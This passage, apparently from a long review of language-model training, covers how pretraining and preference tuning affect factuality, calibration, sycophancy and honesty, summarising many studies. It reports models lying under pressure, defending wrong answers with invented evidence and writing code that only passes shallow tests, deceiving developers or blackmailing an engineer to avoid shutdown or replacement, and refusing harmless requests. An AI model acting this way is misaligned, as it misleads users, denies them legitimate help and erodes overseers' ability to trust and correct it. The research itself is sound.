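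Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, automated the checking and used the results as preference data. Their method has four steps:

1. A Llama model writes several answers to the same request, such as ten short biographies of one person.
2. GPT-3.5 splits each answer into separate factual claims.
3. A program estimates how likely each claim is to be true, and the average becomes the answer's score.
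4. In every pair of answers with different scores, the higher-scoring one becomes the preferred answer for DPO.

The researchers tried two ways of estimating truth. One used a small model to check each claim against Wikipedia. The other turned the claim into a question, such as which instrument Yo-Yo Ma plays, and asked a base model 20 times. If 18 answers agreed, the claim scored 0.9. The second method uses no outside source of facts, so the training signal comes almost entirely from what the base model learned in pretraining.

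Ten biographies of each of 296 people gave up to 13,320 preference pairs, and the medical questions gave a similar number. The best model fine-tuned from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 made 58% fewer errors than Llama 2 Chat in biographies and 40% fewer in medical answers. Llama 2 Chat had been trained with RLHF on far more preference pairs, all labelled by people. Accuracy therefore depends more on what the judgements reward than on how many there are.

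Only the Wikipedia method both added correct claims and removed incorrect ones, though using the model's own confidence came close. The tests covered only two narrow kinds of writing. They also measured success with the same kind of Wikipedia check that had produced the better training data, so the models may have partly learned to write claims that this check accepts.

Later methods try to use these judgements more precisely. *Mask-DPO* (2025) labels individual sentences and trains the model only on the correct ones in the preferred answer and the incorrect ones in the rejected answer, so the model isn't trained to imitate the preferred answer's mistakes. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) applies DPO to pairs of summaries scored by several automatic measures, since no single measure is reliable.

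### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Fine-tuning can also make a model less truthful. If the examples contain facts the model doesn't know, it may learn to answer confidently when it doesn't know the answer. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this with SFT on short factual questions in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024).

They first had to test which questions their base model, Google's PaLM 2-S, could already answer. They gave it each question in ten different prompts, and for each prompt they collected its most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. A fact counted as unknown if none of these answers was right, which was the case for 36% of the facts in their dataset. Another 24% were highly known, meaning the most probable answer was right with every prompt.

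The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it learned them, its accuracy on other questions fell. A simple equation described most of the variation in accuracy:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set made up of known examples the model has learned, and U is the same share for unknown examples. Suppose half of the examples are known and half unknown. Early in training, when the model has learned 90% of the known examples and 10% of the unknown ones, the equation gives an accuracy of 39.8%. Once the model has learned all the examples, the predicted accuracy falls to 36.4%.

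The damage was greatest after 50 passes over a training set of only unknown facts, when the model answered just 55.8% of the highly known test questions correctly. When the researchers stopped training at the best point, after five to ten passes, it answered 95.6% correctly.

Stopping training early or removing the unknown facts avoided most of the harm. Training on facts the model knew but did not always recall gave the best score on the full test, 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for highly known facts. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that models acquire facts mainly in pretraining and that fine-tuning teaches them to use those facts better.

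Most post-training makes far fewer than 50 passes over the data. The experiment also required an answer to every question, so it didn't test whether a model could learn to answer "I don't know". Gekhman and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that DPO might carry the same risk, since a preferred answer from a stronger model can contain facts that the model being trained lacks.

### Why base models are well calibrated

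Calibration is the strongest evidence that pretraining makes a model honest. In its 2023 report, OpenAI measured GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions by grouping answers according to the model's confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The average gap was 0.7 percentage points for the base model and grew to 7.4 points after post-training.

The next-token loss explains why base models are so well calibrated. Suppose in a certain kind of context, one word comes next 60% of the time and another 40%. A model that gives these words probabilities of 80% and 20% has an average loss of 0.78. Changing the probabilities to 60% and 40% reduces the loss to 0.67, the lowest possible. Pretraining therefore rewards a model for matching its confidence to the actual frequencies.

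A reward model, by contrast, can make one answer much more likely without adding any information about which answer is right. Suppose the base model gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B 40%, and the reward model scores A just 0.1 higher. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the formula for the best policy multiplies the odds of A by e^(0.1/0.02), or about 148, which raises A's probability to 99.6%. In practice, training stops well short of this optimum, but it pushes the probabilities in the same direction.

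In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that their large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format, while the RLHF versions were overconfident. Raising the temperature largely fixed this. Temperature is a number that divides the logarithms of the probabilities, so raising it makes the probabilities more even. With two options, a temperature of 2.5 turns a confidence of 97% into 80%. The same temperature worked across several tests, which suggests that RLHF had exaggerated the model's confidence without destroying the information about which answers were doubtful.

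### Stated confidence

Chatbot users normally see a model's words, not its token probabilities. In a 2023 paper, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues asked several tuned models to state how likely their answers were to be right. These estimates were usually better calibrated than the models' token probabilities, often with about half the calibration error. A tuned model can therefore still convey uncertainty in words when tuning has made its token probabilities less useful.

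Miao Xiong and colleagues found that models were overconfident when asked how confident they were, mostly giving figures between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. Jixuan Leng and colleagues traced part of this overconfidence to the reward models used in RLHF. These tended to give higher scores to answers that expressed high confidence, whether or not the answers were good, so training against them teaches a model to sound confident.

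Reinforcement learning on checkable answers can also encourage overconfidence. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. Mehul Damani and colleagues proposed a different reward in 2025, in which the model states a confidence c between 0 and 1 along with its answer:

reward = correct − (c − correct)²

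"Correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. On average, the same guess earns 0.09 points with a stated confidence of 30% and loses 0.4 points with one of 100%. The average is highest when the stated confidence, c, equals the true chance of being right. Training with this reward improved calibration without reducing accuracy, whereas training on correctness alone made calibration worse. Overconfidence thus results from what developers choose to reward, which they can change.

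### Where errors come from and why they persist

Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that pretraining itself leads to errors, even if every sentence in the training text is true. A model that produces only valid answers could also be used to tell valid answers from plausible errors, so producing valid answers is at least as hard as recognizing them. Under their proof's assumptions, the rate at which a model writes invalid answers is at least about twice the rate at which it misclassifies answers as valid or invalid, minus some correction terms.

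Some facts follow no pattern a model could learn. A person's name, for example, doesn't indicate their birthday. Kalai and colleagues estimate the resulting errors from the share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong, because the text contains too little evidence about those facts and the model still has to spread its probability over possible dates.

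The argument applies to models that fit their training text well. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no false statements, but it would predict its training text badly. Post-training could teach a model to give that reply only when its confidence is low.

Kalai and colleagues think this often fails to happen because most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". OpenAI's results for two of its models on a set of short factual questions show the effect:

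| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks slightly above GPT-5-thinking-mini, but it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. If one point were deducted for each wrong answer, GPT-5-thinking-mini would score −4 and o4-mini −51.

The researchers propose telling the model how confident it has to be before answering. If the threshold is t, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, and "I don't know" earns 0. A model with a chance p of being right then expects

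p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is positive only if p is greater than t. At a threshold of 75%, a mistake costs 3 points. The proposal would make it worthwhile for developers to preserve the uncertainty that pretraining produces. However, it works best for questions with a definite answer, and long answers can contain many claims with different chances of being true.

### Early evidence on sycophancy

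Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic tested sycophancy in 2022 by giving models a short description of a user with known opinions, followed by a question. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, matched the user's view more than 90% of the time on questions about philosophy and about research on language. Base models were about as sycophantic as models after RLHF. This suggested that pretraining was a source of sycophancy, since people on the web often talk to others who share their views.

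The blogger nostalgebraist repeated part of the test in 2023 with OpenAI's base models and found no such effect at any size, although some of the tuned models showed it. Base models may differ because of their training text or the prompt format, so there is no single answer to whether sycophancy starts in pretraining.

The evidence that preferences reward sycophancy is stronger. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analyzed Anthropic's human preference data in 2023 and found that matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. The reward model for Claude 2 scored a well-written sycophantic answer above a plain correction 95% of the time. When the correction explained the mistake, the sycophantic answer still scored higher in almost half of the hardest cases. But the language model was already sycophantic before RLHF, which increased only some forms of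 sycophancy.

OpenAI saw the effect in a public product in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check.

### How Olmo 3 became more sycophantic

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* measures sycophancy after each stage of post-training. The researchers used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all 49 models in the study could answer. After each correct answer, the user objected in one of 11 ways, such as asking "Are you sure?" or insisting that a textbook disagreed. They counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer:

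| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.5% | 31.6% | 33.0% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 11.4% | 7.0% | 5.3% |

Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 went through the same three kinds of training, so DPO does not always increase sycophancy. The important difference was which models wrote the preference data. Half of Olmo 3's pairs were the delta learning pairs from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B. When the researchers trained Tülu 3 on those two Qwen models' answers to its original prompts, its sycophancy rate rose to 27.0%.

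The pairs did not openly reward agreement with the user. A model judge found that 5.9% of the chosen answers and 6.4% of the rejected ones endorsed the user's opinion. When only one of the two answers endorsed a false claim by the user, that answer was chosen 10.6% of the time. Read individually, the examples would seem to train the model to correct mistakes.

The researchers explain the result with the reward that is implicit in DPO. If one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels for an answer y is

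ln(probability of y under the chosen model / probability of y under the rejected model)

DPO therefore pushes the student towards whatever the first model does more often than the second, including behavior that never appears in the data. Qwen3 32B gave in to objections 13.6% of the time and Qwen3 0.6B only 0.6%, so giving in had a high implied reward. The researchers trained 15 versions of Olmo 3 on different pairs of models, and the logarithm of the two teachers' sycophancy ratio explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. These are four of the pairs:

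| Chosen answers from | Rejected answers from | Ratio of teachers' sycophancy | Student's sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 0.6B | 22.5 | 38.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 14B | 2.6 | 15.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 4B | 2.0 | 29.8% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 32B | 0.04 | 0.6% |

The ratio doesn't fully explain the sycophancy, because in the middle rows the pair with the larger ratio produced the less sycophantic student. But reversing the labels in the original data nearly eliminated this kind of sycophancy, which is strong evidence that the contrast between the teachers caused it.

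Reversing the labels is impractical because it also teaches the student to prefer worse answers. The student's score on a broad test of academic subjects fell from 56.3% to 39.3%. In about a fifth of its responses, the grading program found no answer, often because the response reached the length limit before giving one. Even without those responses, the student was right only half the time.

Using answers from a broader mix of models worked better. Training only on Olmo 3's GPT-judged pairs, with answers from 23 models, gave a rate of 21.1%. SFT on the chosen answers alone gave 21.3%. Six other methods that learn from the contrast between good and bad answers gave rates of 32% to 45%, so the problem isn't specific to DPO. The rate also rose with the amount of data, from 14.3% after training on 10,000 delta learning pairs to 27.3% after 50,000 and 33.0% after 100,000.

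The results look very different when the user suggests a particular wrong answer:

| Model | User only objects | User names a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B after SFT | 12.5% | 97.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B after DPO | 31.6% | 96.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B after reinforcement learning | 33.0% | 94.5% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.6% | 59.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 13.6% | 54.0% |

When an objection named an alternative, Olmo 3 gave in almost every time even before DPO, so preference tuning can't have caused this form of sycophancy. The two Qwen teachers also behaved much alike on this test, and training the student on the contrast between them made little difference. The claim that DPO more than doubled Olmo 3's sycophancy therefore holds only for objections that don't name an alternative.

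The experiment did not include the Olmo 3 base model, so it doesn't show whether the earlier sycophancy came from pretraining or SFT. The test also allowed only single-letter replies, so the model couldn't defend its answer. It might give in less often in an ordinary conversation. The students all had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the mechanism may be weaker or stronger in larger models.

### Approval without correctness

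Preference tuning could also make wrong answers harder to recognize. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tuned models with RLHF on questions about long passages and on programming problems, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge each answer. People approved more of the answers after RLHF, but the answers were no more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers they approved rose by 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 for the programs.

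The tuned models learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. They also wrote programs that passed the simple tests a hurried person would try but failed more thorough ones. Nobody had told them to mislead, but they were rewarded for favourable judgements, which were easier to get by persuasion than by solving the problem.

This experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF than it first seemed. Researchers who reviewed its code in 2025 reported serious bugs that made the setup unrealistic and the reward unusually easy to exploit. The general risk remains, because a reward model trained on people's judgements can't penalize errors those people consistently miss. How often this happens in well-run preference tuning is unclear.

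### Are larger models more honest?

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure honesty separately from accuracy. It defines a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's belief and is meant to make someone accept the statement as true. In practice, it treats a model's belief as the answer the model gives consistently when nobody is pressing it to deceive.

Each of the benchmark's 1,500 examples concerns a fact that people can check, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The researchers ask the model about it three times in neutral terms, with two further questions if the answer is a simple yes or no. They also give the model a prompt that creates a reason to lie, perhaps by asking it to write a misleading press statement. Another model extracts the claims from its responses, and a program compares them:

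honesty = whether the statement under pressure matches the belief

accuracy = whether the belief matches the facts

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes the six kinds of pressure to lie in the benchmark. Some prompts ask the model for disinformation or invented statistics, others ask it to continue a false draft or repeat an earlier lie, and the rest give it a reason to hide a well-known fact or one from its private instructions. A response doesn't count as a lie if the model has no consistent belief or avoids the question.

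Every leading model in the study lied in a substantial share of cases:

| Model | Share of examples with a lie |
|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 43.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% |

These models date from early 2025 or before, so the table doesn't describe current ones, but it is useful for comparing the effects of training. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.87 (1 would mean identical rankings). The correlation between compute and honesty was −0.60, so models trained with more compute also tended to lie more. Ren and colleagues conclude that differences in honesty probably come from fine-tuning and other design decisions, not just from abilities gained in pretraining.

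In the table, the lie rates of DeepSeek-V3 and R1 differ by more than 10 percentage points. Both started from the same base model, so the difference must be due to post-training. GPT-4.5 used far more pretraining compute than GPT-4o but lied almost as often.

The negative correlation is weaker evidence that scale makes models dishonest. Developers changed their post-training methods as their models grew, so compute was not the only difference. Smaller models also gave consistent answers less often, and a model without a consistent belief can't be counted as lying, which could make small models look more honest than they are.

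The measure was reasonably reliable. Its automatic grades agreed with the researchers' hand grades on 86% of 150 examples. The researchers also asked GPT-4o afterwards, without the pressure, whether its statement had been true. Its replies matched the benchmark's grade in 84% of the clear cases, so the model could often identify the statement as false after making it.

Adding a prompt instruction to be honest raised the honesty scores of two Llama 2 models by 12 and 9 percentage points. Training a small set of additional weights to make each model's internal activity resemble its activity when instructed to be honest raised the scores by 7 and 13 points. Neither method came close to eliminating lies, though both worked without more pretraining.

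Many of the test prompts in effect instruct the model to deceive someone, so honesty conflicts with following instructions. Preference tuning for helpfulness can make a model more likely to comply. OpenAI openly chose to let InstructGPT give dishonest responses if a user asked for them. A developer that wants its model to refuse such requests has to reward refusals during preference tuning.

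## Can pretraining do the work of preference tuning?

Pretraining can teach some of the behaviour that developers usually leave to preference tuning, such as avoiding abusive language or choosing the more ethical of two actions. No experiment has shown that it can replace preference tuning. Researchers who wanted a chatbot still fine-tuned the model after pretraining, and the effect of the pretraining often depended on what the fine-tuning contained.

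### Scoring and rewriting the text

The developers of InstructGPT mixed pretraining text into preference tuning. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, did the reverse and put preference scores into pretraining. Their best method, conditional training, works as follows:

1. An automatic scorer rates every sentence of the training text, or every line if the text is code.
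2. Software puts a "good" marker before each sentence that scores above a threshold and a "bad" marker before each of the others.
3. The model trains on the marked text with the ordinary next-token loss.
4. When the finished model writes, its text starts from the "good" marker.

The model learns what tends to follow each marker, and developers use only the "good" one. The model can still learn grammar and facts from an insulting forum post. Filtering such posts out also made models behave better, but on two of the three tasks in the study it reduced general ability more than any other method did.

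The models had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.3 billion tokens. Each was scored for offensive language, personal details such as names and phone numbers, or breaches of a Python style guide. Conditional training cut the average offensiveness score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Models trained this way did about as well as ordinary ones on standard language tests but worse on programming problems.

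Korbak and colleagues then compared using the scores throughout training with ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on the same kind of feedback. All the models trained on about the same total number of tokens. The model that used the scores throughout produced a personal detail about every 770 characters. Models that used them only for the last half or the last tenth of training produced one about every 560 and 430 characters, respectively.

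The models that got feedback only late in training also got less of it, so the experiment doesn't show that early feedback beats the same amount given late. It also doesn't test RLHF. The researchers tried reinforcement learning but left it out because the results were not competitive with supervised fine-tuning. Even the last tenth of training is a far larger share than preference tuning normally gets.

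Scoring the text can take little compute, because the scorer is only run on the text, not trained on it. The offensiveness scorer was as large as the language model, so it added about a third to the pretraining compute. If the language model had 32 billion parameters, the same scorer would add about 0.1%.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) went further and rewrote harmful text to train SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They used Llama 3.1 8B to turn harmful web pages into explanations that gave context, such as a parent telling a child about lynching. They also turned the worst pages into moral lessons and into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. They inserted a warning tag throughout harmful passages so that software can steer the finished model away from text likely to contain the tag.

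Before any fine-tuning, the ordinary model completed harmful prompts 44% of the time and the safety-pretrained one 11%. Fine-tuning that included examples of refusals brought both close to zero. The difference returned when the researchers trained the models further on harmless school mathematics:

| Pretraining text | Successful attacks after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
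| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| With rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| With refusals as well | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons as well | 20.0% |
| With warning tags as well | 8.4% |

Removing harmful text made the model slightly less safe, perhaps because it never learned to recognize such text. Introducing the warning tags only in fine-tuning left the rate at about 30%. Fine-tuning alone was enough to produce refusals, so the benefit of acting earlier was to make them more durable.

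The rewriting took a lot of compute for so small a model. Generating 100 billion tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP, enough to pretrain SafeLM on almost 160 billion tokens. Developers can reuse the text to train larger models, for which the rewriting would be a smaller share of the total compute.

### Text about how AI systems behave

Web text contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model trained on this text might behave the same way when it is later used as an AI assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens and varying only the text about AI.

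One model saw ordinary web text, and a second saw text from which a filter had removed most discussion of AI. The other two saw ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and acted either badly or well. The researchers then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions and counted how often it chose the misaligned one, such as deceiving its developers to preserve its own goals:

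| Text about AI | Scenarios used to write the documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

The first column is close to a test on the training material, because the researchers generated about 2,800 good-behaviour documents for each scenario. The second column is better evidence, and the good examples had just as large an effect there. The bad examples had no effect on the other scenarios.

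All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO, with data based on Olmo 3's, including 270,000 preference pairs. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, while the model trained on good examples did so 9% of the time. Oddly, the model trained on text about bad behaviour also did better than the ordinary one.

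Preference tuning did not close the gap, but its safety data mostly concerned toxic content and dangerous requests, not deception or power-seeking by the model itself. Tice and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch. A fairer comparison would use preference data with examples of the same choices that the documents described. Tice and colleagues also found that adding the good examples lowered average scores on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

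The effect was much weaker in a model trained more like a commercial one. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (OpenAI, March 2026) reports an experiment on a model about the size of o4-mini. OpenAI trained one copy on 340 million tokens of the good-behaviour documents, another on the bad-behaviour ones, and a third on neither. It then gave all three the same reasoning training, with supervised examples and reinforcement learning on checkable answers but no safety training.

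On the original two-choice scenarios, the models ranked in the expected order, with smaller differences than before. In more realistic conversations, models trained on either set of documents behaved as well as or better than the untreated model, and the good documents had no consistent advantage over the bad ones. On agentic tasks, the three models had similar average scores. OpenAI suggests that any text about alignment may make the subject more salient to the model, however the AI in the story behaves.

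### Teaching principles in mid-training

Later work has concentrated on documents that explain why an AI should behave in a certain way. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show in *Model Spec Midtraining* how training on such documents can affect what a model learns from fine-tuning. They wrote two sets of principles that explained a preference for cream cheese over Brie, one by favouring affordable things and the other by favouring American things. They trained one Llama model on documents about each set, then fine-tuned both models on the same examples of cheese preferences. The first model then preferred cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American political positions.

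The researchers also tried the method on a more serious problem. In their test, a model working as a company's email agent learns that it may be replaced and has a chance to do something harmful to prevent it. These are the average rates of harmful behaviour:

| Training | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the intervention | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on good answers with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
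| Mid-training on principles, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The mid-training used 41 million tokens. For a 32-billion-parameter model, that takes about 8 × 10^18 FLOP, or roughly 6 GPU-hours at the speed of Olmo 3's pretraining, not counting the work of writing the documents. Mid-training reduced the fine-tuning data needed for a given result by a factor of 10 to 60. However, with up to 80,000 fine-tuning examples that included reasoning, Qwen3 did about as well without mid-training.

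In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used a related method at Anthropic. They trained models on stories about AI characters acting well and on documents about the constitution, Anthropic's written description of how Claude should behave. In one test, this reduced how often the model blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down from 65% to 19%. Anthropic says it has applied its new techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

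The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, unlike most of the effects in OpenAI's experiment. The two results don't necessarily conflict. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, so both stages of training encouraged it, while OpenAI's rewarded only correct answers. Anthropic's documents also differed from OpenAI's in explaining a whole character and the reasons for its choices.

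Good SFT data can also produce large gains without any change to pretraining. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 30 million tokens of conversations in which an assistant resists temptations much like those in the tests. This reduced the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also explained the assistant's values, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on just 3 million tokens of thoughtful advice to users facing ethical dilemmas lowered it to about 1%, even though the dilemmas were not the model's own.

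Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, looked for conditions under which the method fails. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships and can either follow a charter of fairness rules or choose the cheapest crew. They trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another copy on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. Each set of documents had 190 million tokens.

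Both copies then trained on the same 8,192 examples, in which the crew required by the charter was always also the cheapest. When the charter and price later conflicted, the first copy followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. When the researchers replaced just 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the opposite motive, those rates fell to 13% and 46%. The first copy could still recite the charter and endorsed it in conversation, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change.

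Mid-training was also a weak substitute for examples of a rule. In another experiment, the charter documents contained seven clauses, but the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five. The model followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model not trained on the charter. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. Most of these experiments involved a single training run and a simple fictional task, and Baines and colleagues expect companies to have better methods than the public ones they used. Still, the results suggest that developers can't rely on mid-training to correct mistakes in their fine-tuning data.

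### Does an early start matter?

Documents about values have an advantage in mid-training because they come near the end of base-model training. Tice and colleagues compared adding their good examples throughout pretraining with adding them only in a short final stage. After post-training, the models chose the misaligned action 13.2% and 15.2% of the time, respectively. The late version used about a tenth as many synthetic tokens, so starting early seems to add little benefit for the extra data.

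Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026). In about 10% of their pretraining documents, they inserted short first-person comments by a character who judges the text by a set of principles. The comments added only 0.55% to the training text, though another model had to write 51 million of them. They trained one model with the comments throughout pretraining and another with the same comments only at the end. Both then had the same supervised fine-tuning, in which the assistant spoke as that character.

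The early start led to more aligned choices in moral dilemmas, and the advantage grew from about 4 percentage points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens to 19 points for a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion. It did not help against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Most of the gain in moral dilemmas disappeared when the fine-tuning data contained ordinary answers instead of ones that matched the character.

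These models were small and often hedged when writing freely, so the researchers had to measure the models' choices by the probabilities they gave to each option. The finding that the advantage grows with scale is based on just two model sizes, which differed in both parameters and data.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* also tested SafeLM, a model known for its pretraining, and found that it refused 33.2% of harmless requests. When SafeLM's base model was fine-tuned on the new data instead, it refused 17.3%, but more jailbreaks succeeded. The excessive caution therefore came largely from post-training.

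Safety measures may work best when they start partway through pretraining. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) introduced them after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens. With ordinary text generation, starting after 20% to 60% often gave the most robust model, especially after further fine-tuning on harmless data. Starting at the beginning worked better when software also steered generation towards safe text.

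### Elasticity

If preference tuning changes a model only superficially, further training might easily undo it. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) use the term "elasticity" for a model's tendency to return to its pretraining behaviour. They argue that it results from the difference in size between the pretraining and preference-tuning datasets.

Their argument treats a language model as a way to compress text. A token to which the model gives probability p can be stored in −log₂ p bits, so a model that predicts a text well can also store it compactly. Now suppose that one model of limited size has to compress a huge pretraining dataset and a small tuning dataset together. It saves the most space by fitting the huge one. Adding a little new data makes the fit to both worse, but by different amounts:

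size of dataset × loss of fit ≈ the same for each dataset

Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker one further. Olmo 3 7B's pretraining data was roughly 23,000 times as large as its preference data, so the formula implies that further training would worsen the fit to the preference data about 23,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data.

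That number shows why the theorem can't describe real training directly. The theorem assumes that the model trains on all the datasets together, in which case the preference data would have almost no influence. In practice, preference tuning comes last, and a small dataset can change the model a great deal because the model is no longer training on the other datasets. The proof also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, which Ji and colleagues identify as its main theoretical limitation.

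The experiments offer more direct evidence. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe answers. Models that had seen more positive or safe examples began this second stage with higher scores, but their scores fell faster. The decline slowed as the models approached their original behaviour.

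The first drop was steeper in larger Qwen models (from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining (from 2 to 3 trillion tokens). The TinyLlama result supports the claim that more pretraining makes tuning easier to reverse, but only for one model and over a small range. The second round of training also pushed the models directly towards bad behaviour, so a falling score doesn't prove that they were returning to what they had learned in pretraining.

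In another test, fine-tuned models were trained to imitate their own earlier versions, and the earlier versions were trained to imitate the later ones. The loss was lower when the later versions imitated the earlier ones. Ji and colleagues take this as evidence that a model returns to an earlier state more easily than it moves to a later one. However, the two directions used different answers, and one set may have been easier to predict.

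Further training on harmless data gives a cleaner test, because none of the data encourages bad behaviour. The mathematics training in *Safety Pretraining* caused a large loss of safety. Minder and colleagues also found a loss after training on 60,000 chemistry examples, with the success rate of a set of harmful requests rising from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Their early-start models kept their lead in moral dilemmas but had no clear protection against harmful requests. Adding 3,000 safety examples to the chemistry data restored the lost safety in every model, so a developer who controls the later training can prevent this kind of damage with little extra data.

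A few recent examples of the exact task can evidently matter more than a much larger amount of earlier description. In the shipping experiment, 164 fine-tuning examples outweighed 190 million tokens of documents, whichever motive the model had learned from them.

### What it costs to test and undo a change

A mistake in pretraining is expensive to find and correct. One run in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 GPU-hours, or $40,000 at $2 an hour, for a model with 6.9 billion parameters. Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 used 1,355 times as much chip time as one DPO run for its Instruct version. If a problem appears only after post-training, the developer has to return to a checkpoint from before the mistake and repeat all the training since then. A DPO run takes hours, and if it fails, the developer can try again from the same base model.

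Preference tuning suits behaviour that developers expect to revise, such as tone, the limits of a refusal or the treatment of a new kind of request. Post-training can also teach behaviour that generalises. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements on dozens of benchmarks. The gains extended beyond the areas used in training and persisted under adversarial pressure.

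The argument for shaping a model's behavior before post-training is that post-training can't cover every situation. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4 blackmailed people in tests because nearly all its safety training was ordinary chat, so when it worked as an agent it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. Earlier training may help most in situations that post-training doesn't cover. It also appeals to developers who release their models' weights, since they can't make later users include safety examples when they fine-tune.

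Changing mid-training takes much less compute than changing pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, an extra training stage of 1 billion tokens reduced misaligned choices to 15.2%. At the speed of Olmo 3's pretraining, that stage would take about 30 GPU-hours. A developer can try several sets of documents on the same base model and discard the ones that fail, much as with preference data. OpenAI chose to study mid-training partly because its risks are easier to test than those of a change to pretraining.

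## How should a fixed compute budget be split between the stages?

For tasks with checkable answers, the best evidence suggests giving most of the compute to pretraining and a growing share to reinforcement learning as the budget rises. That evidence comes mainly from small models that play chess. Nobody appears to have published an equivalent result for preference tuning, so the split that would produce the most helpful or honest chatbot is unknown.

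### The claim of 2022

Ouyang and colleagues argued in 2022 that putting more effort into aligning existing models was then more cost-effective than training larger ones. Their evidence was that labelers preferred a small tuned model to the much larger GPT-3. The researchers limited the claim to their customers' tasks, which were mostly open-ended writing and brainstorming. If customers had mostly asked for difficult proofs or obscure facts, the larger model might have been the better investment.

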